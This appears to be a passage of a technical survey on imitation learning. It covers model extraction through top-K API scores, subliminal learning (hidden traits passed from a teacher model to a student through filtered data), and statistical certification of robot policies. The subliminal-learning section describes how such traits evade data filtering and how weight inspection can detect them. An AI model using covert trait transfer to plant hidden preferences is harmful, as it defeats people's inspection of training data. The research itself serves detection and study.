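Other services return scores for only the K most likely tokens. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, calculate how much uncertainty this leaves about the model's output distribution. If the service reports true probabilities, the uncertainty is at most the total probability of the hidden tokens. For the small mathematics model they tested, this bound averaged 17.6% at K = 20. If the service reports only relative scores, the learner doesn't know how much probability is hidden, and the uncertainty rises to 91%.

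But hiding probabilities does not necessarily protect a skill. Nie and colleagues fine-tuned a model on school mathematics problems and measured how much of the improvement a copy could acquire:

| What the copy was trained on | Share of the improvement acquired |
|---|---|
| Top scores on the problems | 12% |
| All scores on the problems | 56% |
| Solutions written by the model | 96% |

The second copy closed 99% of the measured gap to the original model's probabilities but acquired little more than half of the skill, probably because the scores covered only the text of the problems and so gave the copy no data on what the model does midway through a solution. The third row also shows that the hardness of learning from samples is a worst-case result, since ordinary solutions to school problems don't seem to contain anything like a secret parity.

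### What a copy acquires beyond the demonstrations

A copy can also pick up traits that have no visible connection to its training data. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. In the best-known experiment, a teacher language model that prefers some animal writes sequences of numbers. The researchers filter out anything that refers to the animal and train a student model on the rest, and the student often acquires the preference.

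A theorem explains how this can happen when teacher and student start from the same weights. Suppose training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes one small gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction JᵀJΔ. The inner product of the two changes is

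Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0.

The student therefore never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the input. If the teacher acquired a preference through a gradient step on some loss, the student's step also reduces that loss or leaves it unchanged to a first approximation. The proof assumes that the student and teacher start from the same weights, because otherwise the difference in their outputs would also reflect their different starting points. It covers one small step and doesn't determine how strong the effect will be after ordinary training on sampled text.

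The effect also occurs in a small image network, without any language. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) describes a network with 13 outputs, ten for the digits 0 to 9 and three with no meaning. The teacher learns to recognise handwritten digits using only the first ten. The student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher and learns to match only the three extra outputs, on images of pure noise. It can still learn to recognise digits. The extra outputs depend on the same inner layers as the digit outputs, so learning to match them pushes the student's inner layers in the direction that digit training pushed the teacher's.

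The theorem assumes shared starting weights, but experiments with language models show that the effect can occur without them. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found transfer between models with different starting weights, different training texts and even different architectures. In some models, much of the signal was in how often the teacher wrote each number. One possible reason is that models trained on similar text associate the same numbers with the same animals.

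*The Balloon Effect* (2026) used a model with four billion weights to test whether evening out the frequencies would remove the signal. Evening out a visible pattern in the numbers caused no detectable fall in transfer, and the numbers still distinguished the teachers almost as well as before. A broad ban on certain numbers reduced both transfer and how well the remaining numbers distinguished the teachers. A pattern that people can easily read may therefore be a poor guide to what the student learns.

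*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students that acquire a teacher's trait often also become more inclined towards related traits, so a test for one suspected preference could miss part of the change.

Inspecting the student's weights may work better than inspecting its training data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) compares the change in a student's weights with the directions that correspond to individual words. This identified the hidden trait in nearly all of the 30 students, without using the training data or running the student. The check requires the weights from before and after training, which an engineer who trained the student will usually have.

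## Testing a trained policy on unseen conditions

A bound based on the size of the policy class has to hold for every policy that training might have produced, so it is far too loose for most neural networks, even one as small as ALVINN. After training, only one policy matters, and an engineer can test it directly.

### Why low action error is not enough

The easiest test is to compare the policy's actions with the expert's on held-out demonstrations. When actions are continuous, engineers usually average the size of the errors, but a policy with a low average error can still have a very low return.

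Kim, Nah and Lee (2026), in *RACE*, use two policies to illustrate how a policy can have a lower prediction error and still fail the task. One copies the demonstration closely except for a single action that breaks a cup, while the other is slightly off throughout but completes the task. If an episode has 100 decisions, and the first policy is off by 1 unit once while the second is off by 0.2 units every time, their mean squared errors are 0.01 and 0.04, so the policy that fails looks better. The test also scores the first policy's predictions at the expert's later states, which that policy would never have reached after breaking the cup.

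Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, compared held-out action error with the results of 930 rollouts on a real robot arm that had to put a ball in a basket. Within each type of policy, lower error went with more success, but no more closely than the number of demonstrations alone would predict. Across types, the ranking by error was almost the reverse of the ranking by success, and the type with the lowest error succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts. Part of the reversal arose because the errors covered different numbers of future steps. But two types whose errors both covered 50 steps had nearly equal errors (4.98 and 5.11) and success rates of 38% and 73%.

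Almost all of that difference came from rollouts in which the arm never left its rest position. Held-out demonstrations can't reveal this failure, because the demonstrator always moved. Cutting the idle time from the start of the training demonstrations raised success for the worst type from 2 of 40 rollouts to 34 of 70, and the held-out errors did not predict this improvement.

Held-out error is also a poor guide to when to stop training. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021) found that the success rate can keep rising while the held-out loss rises substantially. In a towel-folding test in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025), further training reduced the squared error by only 16% but raised the success rate from 56% to 92%.

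Some offline scores rank policies better than mean squared error does. One of them, RACE, ignores deviations that are no larger than the usual differences between successful episodes in similar states, and after a large deviation it gives less weight to the rest of the episode. Kim and colleagues used it to rank checkpoints (versions of a policy saved during training) on eight simulated tasks. Its rank correlation with actual success was 0.83, compared with −0.22 for mean squared error. Such a score can help an engineer decide which checkpoints to try on the robot, but it doesn't bound their failure rate.

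### Counting failures

The simplest way to certify a trained policy is to run it n times under independently drawn conditions and count the failures. Each run is a full rollout, so it includes the policy's response to its own mistakes. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1−p)ⁿ. For n = 100, this drops below 5% once p exceeds 2.95%, so 100 rollouts without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 2.95%.

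If a success earns R and a failure earns nothing, the gap to the expert is then at most 0.0295R. This bound holds for a network of any size, whether or not the policy class contains the expert's policy, and even if the dynamics are unstable. But certifying a failure rate of at most 1% takes 299 rollouts without a failure, and certifying a rate of at most 0.1% takes 2,995.

If there are k failures, the upper limit is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly 5%:

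Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ (n choose i)·pⁱ·(1−p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05.

If a policy fails in 3 of 100 rollouts, the Clopper-Pearson bound puts its true failure rate at no more than 7.6%, with 95% confidence. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) uses a slightly tighter version to test a robot that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. In a new setting with no other red objects in view, the robot succeeded in 38 of 50 rollouts, which gives a lower bound of 64.1% on its success rate there.

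For tasks with graded returns, Vincent and colleagues bound the whole distribution of returns. In a simple form of their bound, after 100 rollouts, the true share of episodes below any given return is at most 12.2 percentage points higher than the observed share. The bound holds for all returns at once, so it also limits how common very bad episodes can be.

All these bounds require independent trials from one fixed distribution. Even fading daylight can break this assumption by changing the conditions between trials. Vincent and colleagues advise writing down the number of rollouts and the rule for drawing starting conditions before testing begins. The starting conditions also determine which situations the result covers. The towel-folding test tried each of five starting arrangements ten times, so its success rates describe those five arrangements and may not hold for others.

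### Choosing the best of many policies

Suppose an engineer tests 50 checkpoints in 100 rollouts each, and every checkpoint has a true failure rate of 4%. Each has only a 1.7% chance of finishing without a failure, but the chance that at least one does is 57%. The engineer keeps that checkpoint and falsely certifies a failure rate of at most 2.95%, using a procedure that was supposed to be wrong at most 5% of the time.

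One solution is to run 100 new rollouts with the chosen checkpoint. The other is to divide the allowed error probability by the number of checkpoints, which is called a Bonferroni correction. With 0.05/50 = 0.001 for each checkpoint, all 50 bounds hold together with 95% confidence, and the limit after 100 rollouts without a failure rises to 6.7%. This is close to

log(50/0.05)/100 = 6.9%,

which is the elimination formula for cloning with |Π| = 50. A class-size bound makes the same correction for every possible setting of a network's weights.

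Stopping as soon as the results look good causes a similar problem, because every look at the results is another chance to be lucky. Sequential tests allow for this. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, introduce one called N-SCORE, which tests whether a new policy is better than an old one. It starts with an evidence score of X = 1. After each pair of trials, it multiplies X by

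1 + ξ·(new policy's result − old policy's result).

Results and ξ both lie between 0 and 1, and ξ may depend only on earlier trials. If the new policy is no better, X doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The engineer can therefore check after every pair and stop once X reaches 20. With ξ = 0.5, eight pairs in which only the new policy succeeds are enough, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6.

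An earlier sequential test, STEP, would have detected the difference between the two towel-folding policies after about 20 rollouts of each instead of 50. Small differences require far more rollouts. On another task, where two policies succeeded in 68 and 76 of 100 rollouts, STEP was inconclusive about which was better. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues estimate that about 500 rollouts of each would be needed.

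Partial credit can reduce the number of trials needed to compare two policies. A policy that completes 90% of a task and one that never moves both have a success rate of zero, although the first is better. On five real-robot tasks with a budget of 500 rollouts, STEP used 376 when scoring each rollout as a success or failure, while N-SCORE used 286 with partial credit. These tests only show which policy is better, so certifying that the better one is good enough still requires a bound on its failure rate.

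### PAC-Bayes bounds for imitation

A Bonferroni correction is the same for every candidate policy. PAC-Bayes (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") instead starts with a probability distribution over policies, called the prior, and makes a larger correction the further training moves from it. *PAC-Bayes Control* (2018) applied this to robots by treating each environment, such as a particular mug in a particular position, as one data point.

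Ren, Veer and Majumdar (2020), in *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning*, extended the method to policies learned from demonstrations:

1. They train a network to imitate the expert, with an extra input z of 5 or 10 numbers that captures variation between demonstrations, such as where on the rim the expert grips a mug. They then freeze the weights. Each z now gives a different policy, and drawing z from a standard normal distribution gives the prior P₀.
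2. They draw N new training environments and run policies there in simulation. They then shift and narrow the distribution of z to get a new distribution P with a lower bound on its cost.
3. They calculate the final bound for P.

Costs lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1−δ, every distribution P satisfies

average cost in new environments ≤ average cost in the N training environments + √[(KL(P‖P₀) + log(2√N/δ)) / (2N)].

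The KL divergence KL(P‖P₀) measures how far P has moved from the prior P₀. Because the inequality holds for every P at once, the same N environments can serve both to choose P and to certify it, but the prior must not depend on them.

If P₀ gave equal probability to a million policies and P always picked the same one, the KL divergence would be log(1,000,000), or about 13.8, as in a class-size bound. It is only about 3.7 for the mug-grasping distribution that Ren and colleagues published for N = 1,000, because training changed just ten means and ten spreads, most of them slightly. The square-root term in the bound is then about 0.08 for δ = 0.01. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that PAC-Bayes bounds are most useful in such cases, where the policy class is large but the good policies lie close together.

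The table shows success rates in per cent. Ren and colleagues used a tighter form of the bound to certify them with 99% confidence. The hardware column gives the results of three separate runs.

| Task | N | Cloned policies | Certified after adjustment | Measured in simulation | Measured on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping mugs | 500 | 83.3 | 93.0 | 98.4 | 100, 100, 96 |
| Pushing boxes, easy | 1,000 | 84.2 | 88.8 | 93.7 | 80.0, 86.7, 93.3 |
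| Pushing boxes, hard | 1,000 | 74.9 | 79.1 | 86.4 | 80, 80, 80 |
| Driving around furniture | 1,000 | 65.4 | 74.1 | 79.9 | – |

The certified rates are within about eight percentage points of the measured ones, a small gap for neural networks that act on camera images. They are averages over random environments and random draws of z, so a single policy drawn from P could do worse. Besides demonstrations, the method needs a simulator and a known cost function for the adjustment.

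Testing a policy on new environments can certify a higher success rate than a PAC-Bayes bound. If the 500 mug tests behind the 98.4% are independent trials, the binomial bound gives a success rate of at least about 96.5% with the same confidence. PAC-Bayes has the advantage of not requiring environments to be set aside for testing.

In two of the three hardware runs on the easy pushing task, success fell below the certified 88.8%. Ren and colleagues suspect that imperfect depth images and small differences in dynamics were the cause. But each run had only 15 trials, and the total of 39 successes in 45 is too close to 88.8% to show a real drop. The theorem also doesn't cover the hardware, because all the training environments were simulated.

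### PAC-Bayes work since 2020

*Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) lists several later robot-learning papers, up to 2023, that use PAC-Bayes bounds both to train policies and to certify them. More recent work has extended the theory to reinforcement learning and control. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2025) accounts for the dependence between successive steps of an episode and obtains informative bounds for Soft Actor-Critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (Boroujeni, Galimberti and colleagues, 2025) bounds the cost of neural controllers under disturbances that were not in the training data.

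For an existing large robot policy, rollouts are the easier option. They require no prior and no access to the weights, and the number of trials needed doesn't depend on the size of the network.

### Conditions that the trials did not sample

Both kinds of certificate apply only to the distribution the trials were drawn from. When Vincent and colleagues put another red object in view of the ice-pouring robot, it succeeded in only 4 of 50 rollouts. The certified rate of 64.1% was still valid for the setting without the added object, but it did not apply to this one.

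It is hard to predict which changes will affect a policy. In simulation, Vincent and colleagues found that new colours badly hurt the policies for two tasks but barely affected those for three others, for no obvious reason. *See Less, Specify More* (2026) still describes generalisation as a central bottleneck for vision-language-action models, which control robots from camera images and written instructions. The difficulties it lists include distracting objects and changes in appearance.

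An engineer who can put an upper limit on how often untested conditions occur can still calculate a worst-case failure rate. Suppose the delivery robot has a certified failure rate of 2.95%, and at most 5% of its deliveries take place in conditions unlike those tested. Even if all of those deliveries fail, the overall failure rate is at most 0.95 × 2.95% + 5%, or about 7.8%. The engineer can't use the original trials to check the 5% assumption.

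*Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (Herceg and Antunes, 2026) handles gradual changes instead, by adding a penalty L·ρ to the PAC-Bayes bound. Here ρ is the largest allowed distance between the training and deployment distributions, and L is the most that a controller's cost can change per unit change in the disturbances. A controller that reacts less strongly to disturbances therefore gets a better guarantee. Herceg and Antunes work this out in detail for linear systems. The penalty doesn't suit a cost that jumps from 0 to 1 when a mug slips, because L would be infinite. The engineer also has to choose ρ without data from the new conditions. Vincent and colleagues note that without some assumption about how conditions will change, the policy has to be tested directly in the new setting.
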